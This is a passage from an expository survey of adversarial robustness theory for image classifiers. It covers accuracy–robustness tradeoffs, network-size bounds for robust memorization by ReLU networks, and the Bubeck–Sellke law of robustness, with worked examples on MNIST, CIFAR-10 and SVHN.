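Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, argue that a classifier's continuity may prevent it from being both accurate and robust. They accept that continuous classifiers can be accurate and robust in separate regions of the input space, but doubt that these can always be combined into one continuous classifier for the whole space. If they are right, an ordinary network, which computes a continuous function, could only approximate the ideal classifier poorly.

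The objection does not affect separated classes at ρ below 1. The distance formula is a single expression rather than a set of regional classifiers joined together, and the proof above shows that it is continuous everywhere.

The theorem of Barati and colleagues applies to a different setting, in which inputs have complex coordinates and the decision boundary is, near each of its points, the zero set of a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function. According to the theorem, a continuous classifier exists exactly when a single holomorphic function is zero on the entire boundary and nowhere else. But such a zero set has two real dimensions fewer than the space around it, like a point in a plane, so it cannot divide that space into two sides as a boundary between cats and dogs must. Barati and colleagues say that the theorem does not rule out continuous robust classifiers in general and that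 the question remains open.

Their experiments are also weak evidence. On MNIST, a model trained on ordinary images scored 89.0% on ordinary images, and a second model trained on adversarial images scored 90.0% on adversarial images. A third model trained on both kinds scored 88.6% on ordinary images and 88.0% on adversarial ones. These drops of 0.4 and 2 points could easily come from the training procedure or the limited type of model. On CIFAR-10 their model reached only 25% accuracy, and they drew no conclusion from that result.

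### A training sample in place of the classes

The formula uses the distance to every possible member of each class, but a learner has only a training sample. Measuring distances to the training sample instead turns the rule into the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image.

Suppose a test image is at distance a from the closest training image of its own class and distance b from the closest of any other class. After a perturbation of size s, the first distance is at most a + s and the second is at least b − s, so the label stays correct for any s below (b − a)/2. Separation guarantees that b is at least 2r but sets no upper limit on a.

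On CIFAR-10 the gap between a and b is usually too small to guarantee a radius of 0.031, which requires a gap of 0.062. The average of b over the test images is 0.479. With random labels it is 0.475. About nine in ten training images then have a different label from the test image, so 0.475 is close to the average distance to the nearest training image of any class. The nearest image of another class is therefore only about 0.005 farther away, on average, than the nearest image overall, and the guarantee can cover only a small minority of test images. The proof that a robust classifier exists therefore does not give a useful way to learn one from these data.

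The full population may not be separated either. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that photography and compression lose information, so some images could belong to either of two classes. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on more than a third of them. This is a reason to doubt perfect separation, although one careless answer is enough to cause a disagreement.

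Zhang and Sun go further and estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This ceiling is almost certainly too low. They estimated each class's distribution by spreading probability over a small region around each sampled image, and these regions can overlap even if the classes do not. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 74% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For the ceiling to hold, more than 6% of the test images would need an adversarial example within 2/255 that AutoAttack failed to find with four times that radius.

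### Pixel distance and what people see

Robust accuracy treats the original label as correct for every image in the ball. This makes sense only if people would still give that label to every recognisable image there. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people would do so on MNIST. They altered digits to resemble other digits, some with a program and some by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label.

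| Largest change to any pixel | Success rate, by program | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A change of 0.3 is below the MNIST half-separation of about 0.37, so the distance-based classifier built from the images in the dataset would keep the original label on every digit altered by 0.3. People would disagree with that label on a fifth to a quarter of them. Similarly, a trained network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 agreed with people on only 63% of the digits that the program had altered by 0.4, and on 12% of those altered by hand.

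Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited sample of them might never include the altered digits. The classes can therefore be separated in the MNIST distribution, even though balls around images of different classes must overlap once every image that people can read as a digit is included.

A better measure of distance would avoid this problem, but it would be as hard to build as the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance is aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Someone with such a distance and one example of each class could label every input correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example.

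The mismatch is smaller at the radii in common use. The human study used changes of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST, while Yang and colleagues attacked at 0.1. From a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produces on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (0.031) no longer fit their original label. That radius is less than a third of the half-separation, so a large distance between dataset images does not ensure that the ball around each image contains only one kind of object.

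### Networks trained on the test images

The distance-based classifier is a formula, and a practical network might be unable to compute anything like it. Yang and colleagues addressed this by training standard image networks with access to the test set, using a loss that combines ordinary and adversarially perturbed images.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) | SVHN (ε = 0.031) | MNIST (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
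| Standard accuracy | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy under attack | 99.99% | 99.90% | 99.98% |

The CIFAR-10 network was a 40-layer wide residual network, a common design. This architecture can therefore represent a function that correctly classifies nearly all the test images and the points around them, at least as far as the attacks used could detect, and ordinary training can find such a function when given those images. When the researchers trained the same design with the same loss on the training images alone, it reached 83.87% standard accuracy and 41.75% accuracy under attack.

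This result is about memorising a known set of images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not inherent and comes from current training methods. Their evidence supports the claim that an accurate and robust classifier exists for these test sets and that a network can represent it. It does not show that the training images contain enough information for any method to learn an equally good classifier without the test images, or that the network would classify further photographs correctly.

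### Smoothness, the train-test gap and dropout

To see where current methods fall short, Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply the outputs of their trained networks change near the test images. For each image, they ran a ten-step search for the perturbation within ε that maximises the ratio of the total change in the outputs to the perturbation's size, and they averaged these ratios over the images. The search can miss the steepest direction. Like any Lipschitz constant, the estimate also means little without the margin.

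The CIFAR-10 results below include two methods besides standard and adversarial training. Gradient regularisation penalises a loss that changes steeply with the input. TRADES adds a penalty, with weight β = 6 here, on how far a perturbation can move the outputs from those for the original image. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, switches off randomly chosen units during training.

| Training method | Standard accuracy, test | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images | Steepness |
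|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| Adversarial training + dropout | 85.2% | 87.1% | 43.1% | 31.6 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |
| TRADES + dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8.1 |

Adversarial training produces a network that withstands attack on 93.5% of the training images but less than half of the test images, so it fails mainly on unseen inputs. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is also lower on the test set (83.5%) than on the training set (99.8%).

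The most robust networks are much less steep than the standard one, but low steepness is not enough to make a network robust. Gradient regularisation gives almost the same steepness as adversarial training but only half the accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack differs little between training and test images because it is low on both.

With TRADES, dropout narrows the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.7 to 26.5 points. About 12 of those 16 points come from lower training accuracy and only 4 from higher test accuracy. Dropout helps more on SVHN, where with β = 3 it raises standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

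Yang and colleagues write that dropout lowers the steepness for all methods, but their CIFAR-10 figures contradict this. Dropout raises steepness from 26.2 to 31.6 with adversarial training, and from 23.8 to 34.5 with the combined loss they used for the networks trained on test images. It also slightly lowers accuracy under attack in both cases. Even the best robust network in the table is about nine percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images than the network trained the standard way.

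On MNIST, whether robust training reduced standard accuracy depended on the network. Compared with standard training, TRADES with β = 6 raised a seven-layer convolutional network's accuracy under attack from 86.01% to 98.73% and its standard accuracy from 99.51% to 99.59%. In a smaller, four-layer network, the same method raised accuracy under attack from 59.83% to 93.68% but lowered standard accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the comparison suggests that achieving both accuracy and robustness can require a larger network than achieving accuracy alone.

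## ReLU networks that fit every label on a whole ball

Yang and colleagues showed that a practical network can fit a set of test images and the points around them, but not how large a network has to be to do this for an arbitrary dataset. A network memorizes a training set if it outputs the prescribed label at each of the n training inputs. It robustly memorizes the set at radius ε if it also outputs that label at every point within ε of each input. Neither definition measures accuracy on new inputs.

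The required network size depends on ε and the half-separation r only through the robustness ratio ρ = ε/r. Multiplying every data point and ε by a positive constant, and dividing the first-layer weights by the same constant, changes neither ρ nor the number of parameters.

The results below omit constant factors and powers of logarithms unless a constant appears explicitly. The running example has n = 10,000 inputs with d = 100 coordinates each.

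### Memorizing labels at single points

Ordinary memorization, the case ρ = 0, needs about √n parameters. The lower bound uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family of networks shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some network in the family produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with p parameters is at most of order p². A family that can memorize every dataset of n inputs shatters sets of n points, so n is at most of order p², and p is at least of order √n, which is 100 in the example.

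Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that about √n parameters are also enough, provided that d is at most of order √n. Their network is only 12 units wide but about √n layers deep. It works in three stages:

- The first layers project every input onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and stretch the line until these numbers are at least 2 apart.
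- The next layers divide the line into about √n intervals with about √n training inputs in each. Every interval has two very long whole numbers stored in the weights. One contains the positions of all its inputs, written one after another, and the other contains their labels in the same order. The network selects the two numbers for the interval that contains the current input.
- The last layers read the positions off the first number one at a time. When a position matches the current input, they output the corresponding label from the second number.

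With 10,000 inputs, the network selects from about 100 intervals and then reads about 100 positions. This takes about 200 steps, each with a modest number of parameters, instead of one step for each input.

Fitting n labels with about √n weights works only if the weights are very precise. There are 2ⁿ ways to give n inputs one of two labels, so the weights must hold at least n bits in total, or about √n bits each. At 32 bits per weight, fitting 10,000 labels takes at least 313 weights, and this minimum grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

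The inputs must also be some distance apart. Vardi and colleagues cite a proof that, without this assumption, memorization requires a number of parameters proportional to n. In their own bound, the smallest distance between inputs appears only inside a logarithm.

This network is fragile because it projects inputs onto a line. The projection guarantees only that two inputs at distance δ remain about δ/(n²√d) apart, while a perturbation along the line keeps its full length. In the example, the factor 1/(n²√d) is one billionth, so the construction guarantees robustness only for ρ of about that size.

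### Projecting balls instead of points

Projecting onto more than one dimension preserves more of the distance between inputs. A random projection from d dimensions onto m dimensions multiplies the length of a typical vector by about √(m/d). By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, some linear map into m dimensions changes all the distances between n points by nearly the same factor, once m is a sufficiently large multiple of log n.

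Robust memorization also requires the balls to stay apart, which the lemma does not guarantee. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) gives a counterexample with one input at the origin and another at distance 1 along the first axis. For ε = 0.1, the map replaces x₁ with x₁ − 10x₂ and drops the second coordinate. The two inputs stay 1 apart, but the point with x₂ = −0.1 and all other coordinates zero, which lies in the ball around the origin, lands on the other input, so no later layer can give these two points different labels.

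Egosi and colleagues therefore take the differences between points in balls with different labels and look for an orthogonal projection that shortens none of them too much. A random projection onto k dimensions typically scales a vector's length by about √(k/d), and the chance that it shrinks a given vector by a further factor t is roughly tᵏ. With about n² pairs of inputs, some projection avoids this extra shrinkage for all of them when n²tᵏ is below 1, which means t is below n^(−2/k).

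At a fixed k this factor shrinks as n grows, but at k = 2 log n it equals 1/e ≈ 0.37 for every n. A width of order log n is therefore enough for ρ up to order 1/√d, however many inputs there are. In the running example, the bound in their proof allows ρ up to about 0.025 at width 25, whereas they need width d + 6 = 106 to cover every ρ below 1.

They also prove that, for every width k below d, there is a dataset that no network of that width can fit robustly once ρ exceeds 4832 · n^(−2/k). One class densely covers a sphere, and the other covers a larger sphere with the same centre. Any projection onto k dimensions collapses some direction, so two balls with different labels overlap along that direction. Networks of fixed width, such as the 12-unit one, thus become less robust as n grows. But the constant is so large that, at width 12, the bound excludes no ρ below 1 until n exceeds 10²².

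### From balls to cell numbers

Kim and colleagues combine projection with the compact memorization of Vardi and colleagues. If ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), their network has about √n parameters, plus about d for the connections to the input, so it needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, up to logarithmic factors. The construction has four steps.

**Projection.** The first layer projects the inputs orthogonally onto m dimensions, where m is of order log n. This maps a ball of radius ε to a ball of the same radius. The layer then scales everything up by (11/9)√d/r, so inputs with different labels are at least √m apart and the balls have radius (11/9)√d · ρ, which is less than 1/(4n).

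**Shifting the grid.** A grid divides the m-dimensional space into cells with sides of length 1. The diagonal of a cell is √m, so no cell contains two inputs with different labels. A ball could still cross a wall between cells, so the next layer shifts the inputs to put each at least 1/(3n) from every wall. Such a shift always exists because, along each axis, each input rules out an interval of shifts of length 2/(3n), and n inputs together rule out at most two thirds of the possible shifts. Each ball then lies inside one cell, at least 1/(12n) from every wall.

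The network numbers each cell by rounding every coordinate down to a whole number and combining the results like the digits of a decimal number. Rounding down is discontinuous, while a ReLU network is continuous, so the network replaces each jump with a steep ramp in a thin band next to the cell wall. Cell numbers can be wrong in these bands, but no ball reaches them, so all points in a ball get the same number.

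The rest of the network memorizes at most n pairs, each a cell number and its label, using the method described above. This takes about √n parameters.

The second step limits ρ, because one shift has to keep all n balls away from the walls. In the running example, the limit is two millionths.

### Larger balls, in groups

For ρ between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), Kim and colleagues divide the inputs into groups of about g = 1/(5ρ√d) and use a separate part of the network for each group. Each part shifts the grid so that its group's balls lie well inside their cells and no ball with a different label enters those cells. It outputs the right label in those cells and zero elsewhere, and the network outputs the largest of the parts' values.

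Each part has about √g parameters and there are n/g parts, so the total is about n/√g, which is of order n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2). In the example, ρ = 0.0002 gives groups of 100 inputs each. The network then has 100 parts with about 10 parameters each, or about 1,000 parameters in total, compared with 100 for ordinary memorization.

This network is not robust in the usual sense, because it can mislabel part of a ball. Each part of the network handles one group of balls, but balls from other groups can cross the walls of that part's grid and enter the bands where cell numbers are unreliable. Kim and colleagues can make the mislabeled share of each ball's volume arbitrarily small by thinning the bands, but it need not be zero. Random noise would almost never hit the mislabeled points, but an attack succeeds if it finds just one.

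The errors disappear if the network can also use units that jump from 0 to 1, since these can round numbers exactly. The construction of Egosi and colleagues still gives ReLU networks that are correct on the whole ball for ρ up to order 1/√d. It needs about n parameters, by Kim and colleagues' count.

### A network for every ratio below 1

*Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) constructs a network that fits every label on a whole ball, for any dataset and any ρ below 1. The construction uses the ℓ∞ norm, in which balls are cubes, and the paper extends the result to other norms. The classes are numbered 1 to C, and the network predicts the class whose number is closest to its output.

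For each training input xᵢ with label yᵢ, they define a bump

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢ/(2(r − ε)) · S,

where S adds up, over all coordinates, the amount by which x differs from xᵢ by more than ε. The output is the largest of the n bumps, or zero if all of them are negative.

Inside the cube around xᵢ, no coordinate differs from that of xᵢ by more than ε, so S is zero and the bump equals yᵢ. If a point x lies in the cube around an input with a different label, that input differs from xᵢ by at least 2r in some coordinate, so x differs from xᵢ there by at least 2r − ε. This exceeds ε by at least 2(r − ε), so the bump is at most zero at x. Bumps from other inputs with the same label never exceed that label, so the largest bump has the correct value throughout the cube.

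The network computes the bumps one after another, using two layers for each. Up to d units pass the input along, 2d units measure how far each coordinate lies above or below the allowed range, and one unit keeps the largest value so far. The width is therefore 3d + 1 and the depth 2n + 1. The network has (n − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters, about 12 million in the running example. Kim and colleagues also count the zeros in the weight matrices, which raises the parameter count from order nd to order nd².

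The size does not depend on ρ, but the weights do, because the factor 1/(2(r − ε)) grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid this with a second network whose Lipschitz constant is 1/r in the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest possible for scores of +1 and −1 at the training inputs. Its score has the sign of the nearest training input's label, and the score's size falls linearly from 1 at that input to 0 at distance r. The network has about nd log d nonzero parameters, and its weights stay bounded as ρ approaches 1.

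Both networks can be constructed in polynomial time, but finding a small one can be much harder. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of depth 2 and width 2 can robustly memorize a given dataset at a given radius.

For ρ above 1/(5√d), Kim and colleagues reduce the parameter count by first applying an orthogonal projection onto m dimensions. Inputs with different labels are still at least 0.8 · √(m/d) · r apart after the projection, so the balls remain disjoint if ρ is below 0.4 · √(m/d). An m proportional to ρ²d is therefore enough. The network of Yu and colleagues then needs a width of order ρ²d and only about nm² parameters, which is of order nd²ρ⁴.

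### A dataset that needs a wide first layer

The lower bounds come from datasets built to be difficult. To show that robustness can require width, Kim and colleagues place one input with label 1 at the origin. The other d inputs, all with label 2, lie at distance 1 from the origin, one on each of the d axes. The half-separation is 1/2, so ε is ρ/2.

Without perturbations, a single hidden unit can classify this dataset by adding up the coordinates and comparing the sum with 1/2. The resulting boundary is at distance 1/(2√d) from every input, so this unit is enough for every ρ below 1/√d.

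A first layer with m units multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows. If m is less than the input dimension d, the vectors that W sends to zero form a subspace of dimension at least d − m, called the null space of W. Two inputs that differ by a vector in the null space produce the same first-layer values and therefore the same output.

Subtracting the points in the ball around the origin from the points in the ball around the j-th axis input gives a ball of radius 2ε = ρ around that axis input. None of these differences may lie in the null space, so every axis input must be at least ρ away from it. The squared distances from the d axis inputs to a subspace of dimension d − m add up to m. Their average is m/d, so at least one axis input is within √(m/d) of the null space. Therefore ρ is at most √(m/d), and the width m is at least ρ²d.

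Suppose d = 3 and the first layer has a single unit, which computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃. Each axis input is then 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 from the null space. At ρ = 0.6, perturbations of up to 0.3 are allowed. An attacker can move the origin to (1/6, 1/6, −1/6) and the first axis input to (5/6, −1/6, 1/6), each a distance of about 0.289. The unit computes 1/2 at both points, so the network gives them the same output.

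If n − 1 is less than d, the same argument with n − 1 axis inputs gives a width of at least ρ²(n − 1). If n is greater than d + 1, we can place the extra inputs far out along one axis, where they don't change the half-separation. The general bound is therefore ρ² · min(n − 1, d), and for each n and d, a single dataset gives it for every ρ between 0 and 1.

At ρ = 0.5 in the running example, the first layer needs at least 25 units. Each unit has 100 weights and an offset, so the layer has at least 2,525 parameters. When n is greater than d, the required width matches that of Kim and colleagues' own networks at every ρ, up to logarithmic factors.

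### Two balls that fix many labels

A second lower bound also uses the VC dimension. Fitting a label on a whole ball fixes the label of every point in it, so two training inputs can fix many labels, compared with only two in ordinary memorization. Kim and colleagues use this to shatter more points than there are training inputs.

Let k be 1/(1 − ρ²), rounded down. Take any labelling, with plus and minus, of the k points at distance 1 along the first k axes. Let s be the vector whose j-th coordinate is +1 if the j-th point is labelled plus and −1 if it is labelled minus, with zeros in any remaining coordinates. The dataset for this labelling has one positive input, s, and one negative input, −s.

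These two inputs are 2√k apart, so half their separation is √k and ε is ρ√k. By the choice of k, ρ² is at least 1 − 1/k, so ε is at least √(k − 1). A point with a plus agrees with s in its own coordinate and differs from it by 1 in the other k − 1, so its distance from s is √(k − 1). It therefore lies inside the ball around s or on its surface. A point with a minus is equally close to −s. So a continuous network that robustly memorizes the two inputs must give all k points their chosen labels.

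Each copy of this arrangement uses two of the n inputs, so n/2 copies placed far apart shatter about kn/2 points. Since a network with p parameters has VC dimension at most of order p², the network needs at least about √(n/(1 − ρ²)) parameters. This holds for ρ up to √(1 − 1/d), where the bound reaches √(nd). For larger ρ, the bound stays at √(nd) because the construction has no more axes to use.

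In the running example, the bound rises from 100 at ρ = 0 to only 115 at ρ = 0.5 and 229 at ρ = 0.9, then reaches 1,000 at ρ = 0.995. At moderate ratios, the width requirement is the stricter of the two.

### The gap between sufficient and necessary

Kim and colleagues add the two lower bounds. At ρ = 0.5 in the example, the first layer accounts for (25 + 1) · 100 = 2,600 parameters and the VC argument for 115, so some dataset requires about 2,700 parameters. Their upper bound is nd²ρ⁴ = 10,000 · 10,000 · 0.0625, or about 6 million. The table gives both bounds at other ratios, omitting constants and logarithms but including the d parameters for the input connections.

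| ρ | Sufficient for every dataset | Necessary for some dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 3,300, with a small share of each ball wrong | 200 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 6 million | 2,700 |
| 0.9 | 66 million | 8,400 |

The figures in the middle column show how the requirement grows, and actual networks from these proofs would be larger. When ρ is at least 1/3, Kim and colleagues use the network of Yu and colleagues in all d dimensions, without projecting, and treat ρ⁴, which is then at least 1/81, as a constant. When ρ is below 1/3, they project onto at least 600 log n dimensions, or about 5,500 when n is 10,000. Projecting gains nothing when there are only 100 coordinates, so their proof uses the same kind of network for the last three rows, with on the order of nd² = 100 million parameters.

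The factor of more than 2,000 between the bounds at ρ = 0.5 comes mainly from depth. Both bounds agree on the width, but the known networks use about n layers of that width, while the width argument covers only the first layer. Ordinary memorization saves depth by packing many labels into one weight. Kim and colleagues could use that method only for small balls, and they do not determine the true requirement at larger ratios.

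A network can therefore be robust without extra parameters only when the ratio is tiny. When the ratio is near 1, some datasets need a first layer about as wide as the input, even though 12 units per layer are enough to fit the same labels at single points.

### Ratios for image datasets

Attacks on images usually use the ℓ∞ norm, for which Kim and colleagues prove a stronger width requirement. If ρ is above 1/2, some dataset needs a first layer with at least min(n − 1, d) units. If ρ is at most 1/2, the lower bound is still ρ² · min(n − 1, d). Yu and colleagues had already shown that some datasets and radii require width d when n is greater than d, but according to Kim and colleagues, that result covered only ρ of 0.8 or more.

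For the dataset with one input at the origin and d on the axes, the jump at ρ = 1/2 can be explained by the null space of the first layer. Any nonzero vector in the null space can be rescaled so that one coordinate is 1/2 and no other exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. The rescaled vector is still in the null space, and its ℓ∞ distance from the corresponding axis input is 1/2. Since the axis inputs must be at least ρ away from the null space, the null space can contain only zero when ρ is above 1/2, which requires at least d units in the first layer.

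Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images in the ℓ∞ norm too, so the resulting ratios can be compared with this requirement. The last column of the table shows how wide the first layer would have to be if the images were as difficult as the worst dataset with the same n, d and ρ.

| Dataset | Coordinates d | ε | ρ | Worst-case first-layer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 58 |
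| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.29 | 263 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.66 | 3,072 |

The ratio for SVHN is above the threshold of 1/2, and the ratio for CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106, would cross it at ε = 0.053. These ratios use ℓ∞ distances, so they cannot be used in the ℓ2 bounds. A change of 0.031 in all 3,072 coordinates has an ℓ2 length of 1.7, and calculating the corresponding ratio would require the ℓ2 distances between the images.

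The theorem guarantees only that some dataset needs the width in the table, not that these images do, and nothing suggests that photographs resemble one input at the origin surrounded by inputs on every axis. Some datasets need only two hidden units at every ρ below 1, whatever n and d are. This holds if a flat gap as wide as the smallest distance between two classes separates them. The ratio for SVHN also depends on its closest pair of differently labelled images, so it could be smaller if the network were allowed to fail on a few images.

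Even the worst case would not require an unusually wide network. A convolutional layer, the usual first layer for images, has 16,384 units with 16 filters on a 32 × 32 image. That is more than five times the width in the SVHN row. The layer reuses the weights of its small filters at every position, so the parameter counts above, which assume a separate weight for every connection, do not apply to it.

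Unlike the lower bounds, the upper bounds apply to every dataset, including these images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bump network of Yu and colleagues would have 100,001 layers and about 1.8 billion nonzero parameters. It would correctly classify every point within 0.031 of each training image. But each bump falls to zero once a single pixel differs from the training image by 0.181. A typical test image differs from its nearest training image by about 0.47 in some pixel, so the network would output zero and assign the test image to class 1, whatever the image shows.

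## How many parameters a smooth fit to noisy labels needs

Typical data may need far fewer parameters than the worst-case datasets behind the lower bounds for robust memorization. For random d-dimensional data, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L needs about nd parameters to fit n noisy labels closely, whereas about n are enough for the fit alone. They measure robustness by the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L and do not require the label to be constant on a ball around each data point.

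### Fitting below the noise level

Suppose the inputs are random draws from a distribution in d dimensions and the labels y lie between −1 and 1. Let g(x) be the average label of an input x, and let z = y − g(x) be the noise. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label given the input, averaged over inputs. For example, if the correct label is +1 or −1 and 5% of labels are flipped at random, g(x) is 0.9 or −0.9 and σ² is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

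Predicting g everywhere would give a training error, the mean squared difference from the labels, of about σ². A function with a clearly lower training error has fitted some of the noise. The fit margin γ is σ² minus the function's training error, so γ equals σ² for a function that reproduces every label exactly.

Take a class of functions with p adjustable parameters, such as all networks with a given architecture. Under the assumptions below, with high probability over the training sample, every function in the class with fit margin γ has

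L ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Since σ is at most 1, L is at least of order γ√(nd/p). The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it doesn't matter which training method selected the function.

### The assumptions

The first assumption, isoperimetry, limits how much a Lipschitz function can vary over the data. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

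P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

The values of f are then usually within about L√(c/d) of their average. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere and a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate both have this property, with a c that does not grow with d. On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the first coordinate has L = 1 and ranges from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. A function whose typical values differ by about 1 on this sphere needs an L of about 55.

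The theorem also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one with a component for each kind of image, if the number of components is small compared with nγ². It holds for data on some curved surfaces inside the input space too, with d as the dimension of the surface. This matters for photographs, which probably vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

The second assumption is that the labels are noisy. If σ² is zero, no training error can lie below it, so the law does not apply. The law could not extend to all clean labels, because if the label is a linear function of the input, a linear function with d + 1 parameters fits any number of examples without L growing.

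The amount of noise in image labels is hard to estimate. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If these errors were random flips between two classes, σ² would be 0.13 and an exact fit would need an L of order 0.36 · √(nd/p), so even rare errors would matter. But σ² measures only the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known, so a mistake that every annotator would make on the same image adds nothing to it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law also does not apply if training stops before the error falls below σ².

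The last two assumptions are that the parameters lie in a region whose diameter W grows at most polynomially with n and d, and that moving the parameters by a distance s changes the function's output at any input by at most Js. The bound depends on W and J only logarithmically.

For a network with D layers, J can grow exponentially with D, which weakens the bound to √(nd/(Dp)). On its own, this would favour deep networks over wide ones, but Bubeck and Sellke show that the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layer norms, the crude upper bound on L, stays polynomial. A weight that a convolutional layer reuses at many positions counts as one parameter.

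### The proof

The first step shows that a function with a positive fit margin must be correlated with the noise. Its training error is

mean of (y − f)² = mean of z² + 2 · mean of z(g − f) + mean of (g − f)².

On a large sample, the mean of z² is close to σ², and the mean of zg is close to zero because the noise has mean zero at every input. The last term is never negative. Therefore, if the left side is at most σ² − γ, the mean of z · f(x) over the training inputs must be at least about γ/2. The formal proof uses γ/4 to allow for random fluctuations.

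The second step takes a single function f, fixed before anyone sees the data, and asks how likely this correlation is. By isoperimetry, f(x) is the sum of its average and a fluctuation of order L/√d. The average adds almost nothing to the correlation, because positive and negative noise cancel. The fluctuations are multiplied by independent noise, and the mean of n such products has a standard deviation of at most order L/√(nd). A correlation of γ/2 is then about γ√(nd)/L standard deviations away from zero, which has a probability of at most about

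exp(−a · ndγ²/L²)

for some constant a > 0.

The exponent is quicker to derive when the labels are coin flips and the fit is exact. By isoperimetry, at least one of the values +1 and −1 must be very unlikely for f, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). An exact fit requires f to take that unlikely value at about half of the n inputs, so its probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. If f took only the values +1 and −1 and L had no limit, the probability would be 2⁻ⁿ. Limiting L therefore changes the exponent from about n to about nd/L².

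The third step counts the functions. A class with p parameters is infinite, but functions with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal outputs. So about (60WJ/γ)^p parameter settings are enough for every function in the class to be within γ/8 of a function given by one of those settings. This number equals exp(p · log(60WJ/γ)).

Finally, the probability that at least one function in the finite set fits the noise is at most the number of functions times the probability for each one:

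exp(p · log(60WJ/γ) − a · ndγ²/L²).

This is tiny unless L is at least of order γ√(nd/(p · log(60WJ/γ))), and this lower bound on L is the law. The additional factor 1/σ comes from refining the second step to use the typical size of the noise instead of its maximum, which requires d to be large compared with L²σ²/γ².

The counting step also shows why compressing a large network into a small one does not remove the need for many parameters. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, the finite set has about exp(s · log(60pWJ/γ)) members, so s replaces p in the bound and p matters only through the logarithm.

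This version of the law uses squared error. Bubeck and Sellke extend it to other bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the prediction. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a further extension, by Das and colleagues, to a family that includes common classification losses.

### 50,000 inputs with 3,072 coordinates

The training set of CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Suppose that a dataset of this size has isoperimetric inputs of length about 1, that its labels are coin flips, and that a function fits them exactly, so γ = σ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law gives these values:

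| Parameters p | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 154 million | 1 |

When p = n, the bound on L is √d. At a training input where the score is +1 or −1, an L of 55 guarantees that the score keeps its sign only within a distance of 1/55 ≈ 0.018, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart.

The table is a guide to how the requirement scales with n, d and p, but the theorem does not prove the values in it, because the theorem's constants are large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which divides the bound by 512 and multiplies p by a logarithmic factor of at least 3.9. For Gaussian inputs, where c is 1, the 55 in the first row becomes less than 0.06. Two inputs with opposite labels at a distance of 1.4 already require L to be at least 2/1.4, or about 1.4. When p = n, the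 explicit bound exceeds this only if d is above about two million. Peter does not claim that the constants are the best possible.

### A construction that matches the law

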